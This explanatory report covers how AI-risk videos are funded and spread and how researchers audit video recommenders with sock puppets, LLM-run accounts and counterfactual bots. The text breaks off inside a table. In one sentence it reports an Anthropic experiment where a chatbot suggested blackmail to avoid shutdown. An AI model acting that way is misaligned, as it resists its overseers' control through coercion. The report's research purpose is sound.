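80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, started its own video channel, AI in Context, in 2025. The channel's first film was based on "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies rapidly build superhuman AI and lose control of it. The film took about nine weeks to make and cost around $160,000, including staff time.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in November 2025 that groups like these had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a handful of donors. Most of that money can't have gone into videos. The Future of Life Institute's $100,000 a month comes to $1.2 million a year, and for a decade the donors mainly funded research and efforts to persuade elite institutions. Hall's data also weaken Sacks's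 argument, since 92% of the resisting content is about something other than existential risk. The artists who campaign against AI on TikTok have their own hashtags and rituals and seem to have organized themselves. Charitable money might still account for a good part of the remaining 8%.

Some of the explainers in Law's database come from companies that develop AI, such as Google, and she sees a conflict of interest if those videos affect whether people think AI needs regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a major investor in AI, runs a fellowship for creators. a16z's *A Creator Fellowship at the Inflection of Culture & Technology* lists speakers from AI companies including ElevenLabs and Krea. A fellowship like this could lead to more adopting videos without anybody paying for a political message. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump are more openly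 political and attack the AI safety movement as "doomers". Viewers may not realize that either side has sponsored a video unless the creator discloses it.

### What a minute of attention costs

People had watched the AI 2027 film for 1.4 million hours by December 2025. The film cost $160,000, which works out to about 525 minutes of viewing per dollar. The channel's second film, about the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and was watched for 419,000 hours, or about 144 minutes per dollar.

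Both films drew much more attention per dollar than advertising does. According to an informal comparison of AI safety channels in September 2025, a dollar spent promoting a YouTube video buys an estimated eight minutes of attention, about the same as a Super Bowl ad. Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to specialize in AI safety, got around 32 minutes per dollar over ten years in the same comparison, based on rough guesses about his costs.

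The comparison became much less reliable once it adjusted for quality. The adjustment multiplied the minutes by scores for how influential the audience was, how well the message came across, and how much the scorer agreed with it. One creator said the data on his short videos were wrong, and his corrections raised his result from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. 80,000 Hours is similarly unsure how to value its own films. It thinks an hour of watching might be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.

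### What creators' own figures reveal about distribution

The AI 2027 film is also a rare example of an AI-risk video whose spread can be traced. 80,000 Hours expected it to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and it had 8.9 million by December 2025. Only about 4% of those views came from outside YouTube, through links in messages, newsletters and other websites. The remaining views, about 8.5 million, came from within YouTube.

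Most of the film's views probably came from YouTube's recommendations. The channel was brand new, so few viewers can have already been subscribed, although it gained about 197,000 subscribers afterward. But the 96% of views that came from within YouTube include views from people who searched for the film, so 96% is an upper limit on the share from recommendations.

The film's click-through rate, the fraction of people who click on a video when they see its title and thumbnail, rose over time. This is unusual because the first people shown a video are often the most interested in it. 80,000 Hours, which had announced the film in a newsletter with 500,000 recipients, concluded that the viewers YouTube found later liked the film even more than the early ones. That may be right, but the team was also testing new titles and thumbnails throughout, which it considered crucial to the film's success.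 Better titles and thumbnails would have raised the click-through rate even if YouTube had kept showing the film to the same sort of people.

A celebrity's recommendation seems to have mattered less. Green urged his followers to watch the MechaHitler film twice so that YouTube would show it to everybody. The team saw no clear effect on views, though it suspected he had brought in subscribers.

Drew Spartz, whose channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz told the audience at a Frame Fellowship event that he then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and that the video went on to get 10 million views.

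One word could do this by attracting extra clicks, which put the alarming video first in the toy example, without any change to the facts in the video. But this is one creator's account of one video, with no comparison. Videos sometimes become popular weeks after release for other reasons, such as a related story in the news. Spartz would have needed to show both titles to randomly chosen viewers over the same period to separate the effect of the word from that of the timing. People are also more likely to tell this kind of story when the change works than when it doesn't.

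The same bias affects almost every view count that creators and campaigners have made public:

| Video | Who made or paid for it | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot experiment, with "murder" in the title | Drew Spartz | 10 million |
| AI 2027 film | 80,000 Hours | 8.9 million |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary | The film's producers | 5.8 million |
| SciShow episode | ControlAI as sponsor | 1.8 million |
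| Another YouTube collaboration | ControlAI as sponsor | 1.6 million |
| Everything on ControlAI's own channel, 2025–2026 | ControlAI | Just over 8,000 |

The first five videos have about 28 million views in total, equal to 70% of the 40 million estimated for all the AI-risk videos in Hall's sample, though the sample can't include at least two of the five because they date from 2025. The comparison suggests that a few hits account for much of the viewing. If so, an average over all AI-risk videos describes hardly any of them, and one more hit could noticeably change the 2% figure.

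View counts also don't show who was watching. Ten million views could come from ten million people or from far fewer who watched repeatedly, and many may already have been worried about AI. The average viewing time for the AI 2027 film was a little over nine minutes, or 29% of its length, so many people left long before the end. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has no good data on who watches or whether they act differently afterward.

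The figures show that YouTube will show an AI-risk video to millions of people when enough of them click and keep watching. It would presumably do the same for an equally engaging video on another subject. The creators know how often people clicked on their own videos, but not what YouTube would have shown those people instead, or how it treated similar videos on other subjects. To find out whether the recommender favors videos about AI catastrophe, researchers need to record everything it recommends, including the videos nobody clicks on.

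## Ways to audit a video recommender, and what each can show

Most audits of recommenders use sock puppets, which are automated accounts or browsers that imitate viewers, and record the recommendations they receive. Others use real people's feeds. What an audit can show depends mainly on what the auditor compares the recommendations with.

### Exposure share, amplification and drift

Suppose a sock puppet watches a few AI-risk videos and then records the next 1,000 videos that YouTube recommends, 100 a day for ten days. Of these, 30 are AI-risk videos. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The exposure share is the fraction of recommended videos that belong to the category:

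exposure share = AI-risk videos recommended ÷ all videos recommended = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%

Whether 3% is a lot depends on the baseline:

amplification = (recommended share ÷ baseline share) − 1

Suppose 3% of the videos recommended to a sock puppet are about AI risk. If a new account with no history gets 1%, the amplification is (3% ÷ 1%) − 1, or +200%. But if the sock puppet also subscribes to some channels, and 5% of the videos on its subscriptions page are about AI risk, the amplification relative to that page is (3% ÷ 5%) − 1, or −40%. Campaigners could truthfully use the same audit to claim either that YouTube triples exposure to AI-risk videos or that it cuts exposure by two fifths. Comparing with a new account shows how YouTube responds to an interest in the subject, while comparing with the subscriptions page shows how its recommendations differ from the viewer's own choices.

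A baseline can also show that a viewing history reduces exposure, which the exposure share alone would hide. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) audited YouTube in Kyrgyzstan and found that sock puppets that had watched ten Kyrgyz-language children's videos were likely to see fewer Kyrgyz videos than brand-new users. Without the new users for comparison, an auditor might have credited the viewing history for any Kyrgyz videos that appeared.

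Amplification percentages become unstable when the baseline is small, as it may well be for AI-risk videos. If the new account had seen one AI-risk video in 1,000 instead of ten, the amplification would jump from 200% to 2,900%, and if it had seen none, the formula would divide by zero. Subtracting the shares is safer, and here gives 3% − 1%, or two percentage points.

Drift is the change in exposure share as an account keeps watching. If 10 of the first 500 recommendations were AI-risk videos (2%) and 20 of the last 500 were (4%), the drift is +2 percentage points. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) separates three changes that a single drift figure can combine. A feed may fill up with whatever the account likes, shift from a neutral interest to a contentious one, or shift toward one side of the contentious subject.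 An account that watches AI-risk videos might therefore get more videos about AI in general but no more about catastrophe, or it might get more videos about catastrophe with the same mix of alarmed and dismissive ones.

### Fresh accounts

The simplest audit is to open a new account, scroll, and count the videos that appear. It requires almost no resources and shows what a service offers a user it knows very little about.

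The video-editing company Kapwing did this on two services. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, a tester scrolled through the first 500 videos on a new TikTok account in 2026 and judged 294 of them (59%) to be "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality videos made with AI. For the earlier *AI Slop Report*, a tester counted 104 AI-generated videos (21%) among the first 500 on a new YouTube Shorts feed. Both tests counted videos by how they were made, so they would leave out a professor warning about extinction on camera and don't measure how often either service recommends videos about AI risk.

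The TikTok test is still a good example of what one account can support. It shows that a new user can get a feed made up mostly of AI-made videos, but not that new users typically do. If the 500 videos were independent draws, the true share would probably be within about 4 points of 59%. But they all went to the same account, and how long the tester lingered on the early videos may have influenced the later ones.

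The comparison between the services is even weaker, because the YouTube data date from October 2025 and the TikTok data from May 2026. AI-made videos may have become more common everywhere in those seven months. Kapwing also concedes that only Google can say whether the YouTube figure reflects the algorithm or the number of such videos uploaded.

Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos from the pages of popular TikTok tags, but none of the tag categories is a satisfactory baseline for the new account's feed, partly because TikTok also chooses which videos to feature on a tag's page. AI slop made up 57.4% of the videos in the Kids category, 35.0% in Science and Education and 1.3% in Fashion. The feed therefore amplified AI slop by about 2% relative to Kids, 68% relative to Science and Education and more than 4,000% relative to Fashion.

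### Scripted sock puppets

A scripted sock puppet first builds a watch history by playing training videos chosen by the researchers. It then follows a fixed rule for what to click while the software records every recommendation. Researchers run many copies with different histories and compare the recommendations they receive. Since a program does the clicking, differences between the groups can't come from differences in taste.

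Escher and colleagues tested YouTube with sock puppets, each a separate browser that they used only once so that no history carried over. Each sock puppet watched ten videos for about five minutes each, then took eight random steps through the site, either choosing a recommendation or returning to the home page. It recorded the top six recommendations at each step. The researchers ran 47 trials with the history of a child who watches Kyrgyz videos and similar numbers with other histories. Anyone with a few computers can run this kind of test, although people may still have to label the videos.

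The main weakness is that people don't watch YouTube the way the script does. A person who has seen ten AI-risk videos in a row has usually also watched videos on other subjects, and doesn't choose the next one at random. The script's design can also determine the result, as one group of researchers showed by examining the audits themselves.

### How auditors' choices change their conclusions

Earlier audits of YouTube disagreed about whether it pushed viewers toward the mainstream or the fringe. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) suspected that this was partly because the audits used different methods. They tested that explanation in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, presented at ICWSM, an academic conference on social media.

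Their sock puppets trained on 32 videos. One training set came from fringe online forums, such as those for climate skeptics and flat-earthers, and its videos averaged 25,000 views. The other covered the same subjects with popular videos averaging 5.9 million views. Each sock puppet then opened a seed video, either a fringe one with 7,100 views or a mainstream one with 3.8 million. From the seed, the researchers followed five paths of recommendations, each ten steps deep. They used a separate, identically trained sock puppet for each path, because watching a video on one path would have affected the suggestions on the next.

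Two identical sock puppets don't get identical recommendations, so the researchers measured the chance variation by running matching copies within seconds of each other. They then tested whether changing one setting made the recommendations differ more. They collected 96 branching sets of recommendations and compared the videos' views, the variety of channels, and the similarity of titles and descriptions.

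| Choice | Options compared | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Seed video | Mainstream or fringe | Large effect on views, smaller effect on content |
| Training videos | Mainstream or fringe | Usually smaller than the seed's effect |
| Identity | Logged-in account or browser cookies | None detected |
| Watch history | Kept or cleared | Clearing brought more popular videos and different content |
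| Time watched | 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of each video | None detected |
| Way of opening a video | Mouse click or loading its address | None detected |
| Place in the list | First or last suggestion | None in views or channels |
| Depth | First or tenth step | Large effect on views, channels and content |

The seed video affected recommendations more than the training videos did. Changing the seed shifted the average views of recommended videos by 1.5 million after mainstream training and 2.9 million after fringe training. Changing all 32 training videos shifted the average by 0.8 million with the mainstream seed and 1.8 million with the fringe seed. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias, because the last video watched can outweigh dozens of earlier ones. Depth had an even larger effect. Suggestions next to the seed averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth step averaged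 6.0 million and came from fewer channels.

An auditor using identical sock puppets could get very different results depending on whether they start from a frightening film about superintelligence or a chatbot tutorial. A report that AI-risk videos make up 10% of suggestions means little unless it states which videos the audit started from and how many steps of recommendations it followed.

The recency bias may not apply equally to all of YouTube. Chandio and colleagues used only one seed of each kind, and the two differed in subject as well as popularity. They also recorded only the suggestions shown with a video. Training probably matters more on the home page, which relies more on watch history.

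The results that would save auditors money need more caution. Chandio and colleagues paid $8 a month for each account they used. They concluded that auditors can use browser cookies instead, and can stop each video after a tenth of its length. But most of these tests compared only four sets of recommendations with four others. When they compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, the plausible effects ranged from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Another team, whose work with copied viewing histories is described below, found that YouTube's recommendations matched the watch history differently for logged-in and logged-out viewers. For an audit of AI-risk videos, paying for the accounts seems safer.

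### The closed interface

Until August 2023, many researchers could study YouTube's recommendations without sock puppets by using its API, an interface through which other software can request data. They could submit a video and get back a list of related videos, then submit those in turn to map which videos led to which. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, think such studies multiplied on YouTube mainly because the API made them possible.

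Google withdrew the feature on August 7, 2023, after announcing the change on June 12. According to *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025), this effectively ended the collection of recommended videos through the API. Researchers can still use the API to search for videos and look up their details.

Losing the API's suggestions mattered less in one respect, because they were never personalized, as *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) points out. They were based on similarities between videos and on how viewers in general had responded, so they couldn't show how recommendations change with a person's viewing history, such as when someone keeps watching AI-risk videos. The study simulated viewers in a browser for this reason.

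But browser tests are slower and break more easily, and researchers can't rerun the older studies with the same tool to see whether YouTube has changed. One workaround is InnerTube, another Google interface. *MythTriage* (2025), a study of myths about opioid addiction, used it to collect the top four suggestions for each video, then the top four for each of those, through five levels. The study gathered 342,707 recommendation links in three days in December 2024, far more than a few dozen sock puppets could collect, but these again describe links between videos, not any viewer's feed.

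Limits on the remaining data have also tightened. *SwitchTube* (2026) reports that the default daily allowance had fallen from 1 million units to 10,000, enough for 100 searches at 100 units each. YouTube didn't answer the team's application for more, and even managers the team knew at Google couldn't get it approved. The team eventually paid for a second Google service to supply search results. YouTube now has a program that gives approved researchers larger allowances, and in June 2026 it began counting searches separately from other requests.

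Auditors who want to compare a feed with what is generally popular also need a new way to list popular videos. YouTube's API used to supply a list of trending videos, but YouTube abolished its Trending page in July 2025, and the API's list now covers only music, films and games.

### Sock puppets run by language models

Newer sock puppets use a language model to decide what to do with each video or post. Pecher and colleagues gave each of theirs an interest, such as climate change or US politics, and a side to take on it. Their software transcribed the audio of each TikTok video and sent the text to GPT-4.1, which judged whether the video suited the account. The account watched suitable videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

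The team ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days and encountered more than 80,000 different videos. Many TikTok videos have no useful description, so a fixed script that relied on hashtags would have missed them. All but four of the accounts also watched any cooking videos they came across, which gave the researchers a neutral subject for comparison. An audit of AI-risk videos could use the same comparison to check whether TikTok treats an interest in AI catastrophe differently from an ordinary hobby.

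The largest test of this method on a live service took place on X, where users mostly read posts rather than watch videos. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts from November 5, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28, 2024. They wrote 14 personas, based on census data and a survey of political types, and gave each to 80 accounts. GPT-4o read every post in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

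Each account spent four short sessions a day on For You, the feed that X's recommender fills, and four on Following, the baseline, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed. For You amplified them by 23.3% (95% confidence interval 15.8% to 31.9%), which raised their share to about 18.4%. The estimate for left-leaning posts was −6.1%, but the interval ran from −14.6% to +2.1%, so the data are consistent with no change. For You amplified toxic posts the most, by 39.2%, although they made up only 3.9% of the Following feed.

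The averages hid large differences between users. X amplified toxic posts by 80% for accounts with left-leaning personas but did not detectably amplify them for right-leaning ones. It amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for both groups, which suggests that X wasn't simply showing people more of what they agreed with. An audit of AI-risk videos that used only one kind of viewer could miss differences like these.

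Using the same persona for many accounts also let the researchers test how X treats a user's age, gender or location. They changed the attribute that X could observe or infer while GPT-4o behaved as before, so any resulting difference in the feeds would come from X. Averaged over all the personas, the changes had little effect. For particular personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, when about 13 would be expected by chance. Morosini and colleagues regard this part as exploratory.

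The Following feed is a reasonable but not neutral baseline. The language model picked the accounts to follow from X's suggestions page, so X influenced both feeds. For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the amplification reflects both the wider pool of posts and how they are ranked.

This method costs more than a script, since every post requires a call to a language model and a thousand accounts need email addresses, plausible locations and ways to recover when X locks them. It is also unclear how closely the model behaves like a person. Morosini and colleagues had to instruct theirs to react to at least one in every five posts. They argue that realism matters less when comparing two feeds for the same account, which is fair, but a model that likes too many angry posts could still lead X to recommend more of them. *PersonaAct* (2026) tried to reduce this problem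 by training agents on interviews with short-video users and records of their behavior, but it evaluated only two personas.

All of these accounts were new, and services may treat newcomers differently from people with years of history.

### Counterfactual bots

A counterfactual bot starts with a real person's viewing history. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues developed the method in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), using browsing records that the ratings company Nielsen collected from 87,988 Americans. They selected 125 histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos.

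Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about each of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three each chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule: the top suggestion beside the video, a random one of the top 30 there, or a random one of the top 15 on the home page. The researchers compared how partisan the videos on each path were.

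The same comparison works for exposure to AI-risk videos:

difference = share on the person's path − share on the bot's path

To continue the invented example, suppose 6 of a woman's next 60 videos were about AI risk (10%), while a bot with her history that always took the top suggestion got 3 (5%). The difference is +5 percentage points, so she watched more videos about AI risk than she would have by following the top suggestions. If the bot had watched 9 such videos (15%), the difference would be −5 points, and following the top suggestions would have led her to more of them than her own choices did. Hosseinmardi and colleagues mostly found positive differences for partisan videos.

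They call the difference the user's "preference", which slightly overstates what it measures, because the woman was also using YouTube's recommendations to choose videos. If the top suggestion was a cooking video and the third was an AI-risk video, and she clicked on the third, the formula counts the AI-risk video as her preference even though YouTube recommended it. The method shows whether following recommendations blindly leads further than a real person went, but not what she would have watched if YouTube had no recommender, or whether years of recommendations had given her the interest.

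The method also requires many accounts and a lot of viewing time. The team used more than 150 Google accounts, and its bots watched about 811,000 minutes of video, or 563 days. To finish in a reasonable time, the team compressed months of a person's activity into two or three days. It also replayed histories from 2021 and 2022 on the YouTube of early 2023. The records covered only desktop computers.

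The greatest obstacle to auditing AI-risk video recommendations this way could be finding suitable people whose viewing histories can be copied. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found only 144 histories with heavy far-right viewing among the 24,871 they sampled, and these came from 90 people. If devoted viewers of AI-risk videos are just as rare, a panel of nearly 88,000 people would include only about a hundred.

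### Browser panels and donated histories

Researchers can also observe real people. Some buy records from panels like Nielsen's, and others ask volunteers to donate their viewing histories or install a browser extension. These data show what people watch over months, across all their interests.

An auditor can't calculate an exposure share from a viewing history alone, because the history doesn't show what the service recommended. A browser extension can record those recommendations, as the plug-in did in the 2020 study of 527 YouTube users.

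The best panels also record a baseline for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023, researchers collected both the algorithmic and the chronological Twitter feeds of 806 Americans. When Efstratiou and colleagues reanalyzed the data, they found that the algorithmic feed increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of others, whatever the participant's politics. But the difference disappeared once they controlled for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Elon Musk had interacted with them.

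That second step would be valuable in an audit of AI-risk videos. If YouTube amplified them, the reason might be their subject or their alarming titles. Comparing them with equally alarming videos about, say, asteroids or pandemics would help distinguish between these explanations.

The main problem is that people willing to let researchers monitor their browsing may not be typical viewers. In the Twitter panel, 77% of participants leaned left, and the researchers had to match each right-leaning person with a similar left-leaning one, which cut the sample to 376. Participants may also be unusual in ways that matching can't fix. Recruiting them costs money, and few people in a general sample will watch many AI-risk videos. Desktop browser extensions also miss whatever people watch in phone apps.

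### Randomized changes to real feeds

The strongest design randomly assigns real users to different feeds. The groups should then be alike in everything else, including temperament and past viewing, so any later difference beyond chance must come from the feed. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a study in which Twitter, working with outside academics, randomly assigned about 2 million users to a purely chronological feed. Meta has run similar experiments.

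A randomized experiment is also the only one of the six methods that could show directly whether a recommender changes what people believe. Sock puppet accounts have no beliefs to change, and panel data can't rule out that worried people seek out worrying videos. With random assignment, researchers can ask both groups the same questions afterward and compare the answers.

Running such an experiment on a whole service requires the company's cooperation, and the company then decides what to test. Outsiders can run much smaller experiments by recruiting volunteers and altering what appears in their browsers, or by switching the same people back and forth between feeds. Detecting a change in beliefs about AI catastrophe, which is rare in most feeds, might take more volunteers than they could afford to recruit.

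Even a perfect experiment needs a baseline to compare the recommender with. Twitter's chronological feed was an obvious choice, but YouTube's home page has no standard equivalent. Researchers could replace its recommendations with videos from subscriptions, popular videos or random ones, and each comparison would answer a different question.

Randomizing viewers also doesn't measure how the recommender affects creators, because both groups choose from the same supply of videos, made by creators who have already adapted to the ranking.

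## What audits have found about political and extremist videos

Most audits of video recommenders have dealt with politics, largely because of a dispute over whether YouTube turns people into extremists. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), the idea gained ground in 2019, when the journalist Kevin Roose described one viewer's drift into the alt-right. If YouTube worked this way, it might also lead someone from a chatbot tutorial to videos about human extinction.

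### Commenters who moved toward the alt-right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large attempt to measure such a drift. The study covered 84 alt-right channels, which promoted fringe ideas such as a white ethnostate, and 112 "alt-lite" channels, whose creators flirted with those ideas but denied being white supremacists. It also included 85 "Intellectual Dark Web" channels, run by academics and podcasters who discussed subjects like race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views, and 68 channels run by media organizations for comparison.

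Viewing histories are private, so the team tracked people through 72 million public comments. Of the people who had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017, it could still track 619,501 in 2018. About 12% of them had commented on an alt-right video by then, compared with 3.6% of people who had started out commenting on the media channels. Roughly 40% of those commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos.

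These figures show that people moved to alt-right channels, but not why. Someone who argues about race and IQ in the comments could find those channels through friends, a search or another website.

To test the recommender, Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than 2 million video recommendations and 14,283 channel recommendations between May and July 2019, then simulated a viewer who clicked on them at random. When the simulated viewer started on an alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations, it came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 tries. With video recommendations, this happened about once in 2,000 tries. The recommendations were not personalized to anyone's viewing history, and the researchers declined to make bold claims about the recommender's role.

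In 2019, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev found that YouTube's recommendations favored mainstream media over fringe channels. But they simulated viewers who hadn't logged in, so they couldn't see what YouTube would recommend to people who like fringe channels.

### What real viewers watched

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analyzed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. News made up 11% of the time people spent on YouTube, and most of it came from mainstream sources. Far-right channels' share of all viewing time was small but rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019.

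The records also listed the page each person visited just before a video. About 41% of far-right views followed a page outside YouTube, 36% followed another YouTube video and 8% followed the home page. The home page consists largely of recommendations, as do the links between videos, so about 44% of the views could have come from the recommender. Hosseinmardi and colleagues emphasized how many viewers did not come from another video. The equivalent figure to the 44% for mainstream left-leaning channels was 51%, which suggests that far-right channels depended less on recommendations.

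In YouTube sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos appeared at an almost even rate, with slightly more near the start. If recommendations pulled people toward extremes, that rate should have risen as the session went on. Long sessions were also unusual, since 80% of sessions consisted of a single video. People who mainly watched far-right news on YouTube were three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites elsewhere, so many of them probably came to YouTube already interested in far-right content.

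The browsing records didn't include the videos that YouTube offered and people ignored. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension that recorded those too. The study ran from July to December 2020 with 1,181 American participants. The researchers relied on lists from scholars and other experts to label some channels "extremist", such as those of white supremacists, and others "alternative", meaning channels that try to make discredited views seem legitimate. The most prominent alternative channel was Joe Rogan's.

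Only 15% of participants watched any alternative video, and 6% watched an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos. That is about seven people in a sample of this size, so the exact figure is uncertain. About 85% of the views of extremist videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel.

Chen and colleagues also gave "rabbit hole" a strict definition, with four conditions that they applied one after another:

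| Condition (each row adds to those above) | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was in a more extreme category | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer didn't subscribe to any channel in that category | 0.01% | 3.0% |

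Only one visit in 10,000 fit this pattern, but 3% of participants made at least one such visit. If the sample represented all American adults, that would be about 8 million people in less than half a year. Most of them reached only an alternative channel, and 1% of participants reached an extremist one.

The definition could also miss people whom YouTube had influenced earlier. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed to it would not meet the third condition in 2020. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their figures as a lower bound. They found that attitudes recorded in 2018 predicted what people watched in 2020. Their model predicts 383 minutes of alternative videos a week for someone with the highest score for hostile sexism, and 0.4 minutes for someone with the lowest. But recommendations could have affected those attitudes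 before 2018.

### Accounts that follow every suggestion

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. Each puppet watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all with the same political slant, which ranged from very left to very right across puppets. It then opened a seed video and followed YouTube's suggestions for up to 20 steps, as autoplay would.

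YouTube's home page quickly came to reflect the accounts' political slant. The first video on it was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58.0% of the very-left accounts. The videos that followed the seed video hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average went from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts.

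This is weaker evidence against radicalization than it looks, because each average includes only videos in the account's own category. A very-right account's average includes only videos that score at least +0.6, so it has little room to rise from its starting value of +0.77. A turn toward far-right videos wouldn't have affected a centrist account's average.

The team avoided this problem with a second measure, the share of suggestions that came from channels on existing lists of conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic channels. That share rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the accounts came across at least one such suggestion. Critics of YouTube can accurately quote the 36.1% and its defenders the 2.5%, because a small share of suggestions can reach a large share of accounts. If each suggestion has a 1% chance of coming from such a channel, an account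 that gets 45 suggestions has a 36% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁵).

The counterfactual bots that Hosseinmardi and colleagues used, described earlier, produced more reassuring results. Bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the people whose histories they had copied. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Results were similar for viewers on the far left. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) quoted one of the study's co-authors, Manoel Ribeiro, making the same point about radical content. Ribeiro had also led the study of alt-right commenters.

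In a second experiment, bots with a history of either 30 or 120 far-right videos switched to moderate videos. With either history, far-right suggestions beside the video had nearly disappeared after 30 to 40 moderate videos. A few remained on the home page even after 90, and they were more persistent for bots with the longer history.

### Echo chambers, rabbit holes and radicalization

Part of the confusion comes from using "rabbit hole" for several different things. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, separated three possibilities:

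- In an **echo chamber**, people with different politics or viewing histories get different recommendations.
- In a **rabbit hole**, the slant of the current or recent videos determines the slant of the next recommendations.
- On a **radicalization pathway**, recommendations become both more extreme and less varied over time.

Researchers recruited 1,639 American YouTube users in fall 2020. The users worked from their own accounts, and each started from one of 24 seed videos. Some clicked on whatever interested them, while the others followed a fixed rule.

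Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people did, but only when they could choose what to click. The difference disappeared when they followed fixed rules for clicking, so the mild echo chambers came mainly from people's own choices. Rabbit holes were common under both conditions, in the limited sense that YouTube recommended videos with a similar slant to the one playing. The two most recent videos had the most influence on its recommendations.

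Brown and colleagues found no radicalization pathways on average. Recommendations became less varied, but they moved both Democrats and Republicans toward moderately conservative videos. Brookings reported that 14 of the 527 users in the team's earlier study, about 3%, ended up with recommendations that were both unusually extreme and unusually uniform. The match with Chen and colleagues' 3% is a coincidence, because they counted people who moved to a more extreme kind of channel.

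The drift toward conservative videos doesn't prove that YouTube favors them. There may be more conservative videos to recommend, as Brookings noted. Or they may get more views, likes or watch time, according to the blog essay *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026).

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, set up three YouTube accounts posing as American men of 29 or 30. Each watched at least 150 videos about cryptocurrency, Minecraft or male stand-up comedians. A program then recorded the home page every 15 minutes for two weeks. In *Men, algorithms and how YouTube shapes media consumption* (2026), ISD reports that at least 49% of recommendations matched the account's interest. The highest share was 62% in the summary but 68% in the detailed findings. News and politics made up 3% to 8% of recommendations and came from both left and right, and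 ISD found no rabbit holes.

The test would have struggled to find a trail to extremist videos because its accounts didn't click on YouTube's recommendations during the two weeks. It also used only one account for each interest, and none of the interests was political. In 2022, when ISD trained accounts on right-wing creators, YouTube recommended all of them videos that led to misogynistic "manosphere" channels. The difference may come from the training videos, changes to YouTube in between, or both.

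### Two audits of TikTok

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 audit experiments with sock puppet accounts on TikTok's For You feed for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. According to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Audit Finds TikTok Pushed More Republican Content in 2024 U.S. Race*, TikTok showed these accounts more than 280,000 videos in New York, Texas and Georgia. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content that favored their side, while accounts trained on Democratic videos got about 7.5% more content that attacked theirs.

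The researchers built 48 models of what a feed driven by likes, shares and views would have shown, and TikTok's actual feed had a stronger pro-Republican skew than any of them predicted. This makes it less likely that the skew arose simply because Republican videos were more popular that year, but it doesn't prove that anyone at TikTok intended it. TikTok also predicts whether people will skip or finish a video, which public counts of likes and views don't capture.

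The TikTok study by Pecher and colleagues is the most useful of these audits for thinking about AI-risk videos, because it goes beyond party politics. In one part, 32 accounts each started with 25 videos on a single contentious topic, then spent 15 days watching more of the same, along with any cooking videos that TikTok offered. The four topics fared very differently:

| Topic | Videos on the topic in the feeds of eight accounts | Average per account |
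|---|---|---|
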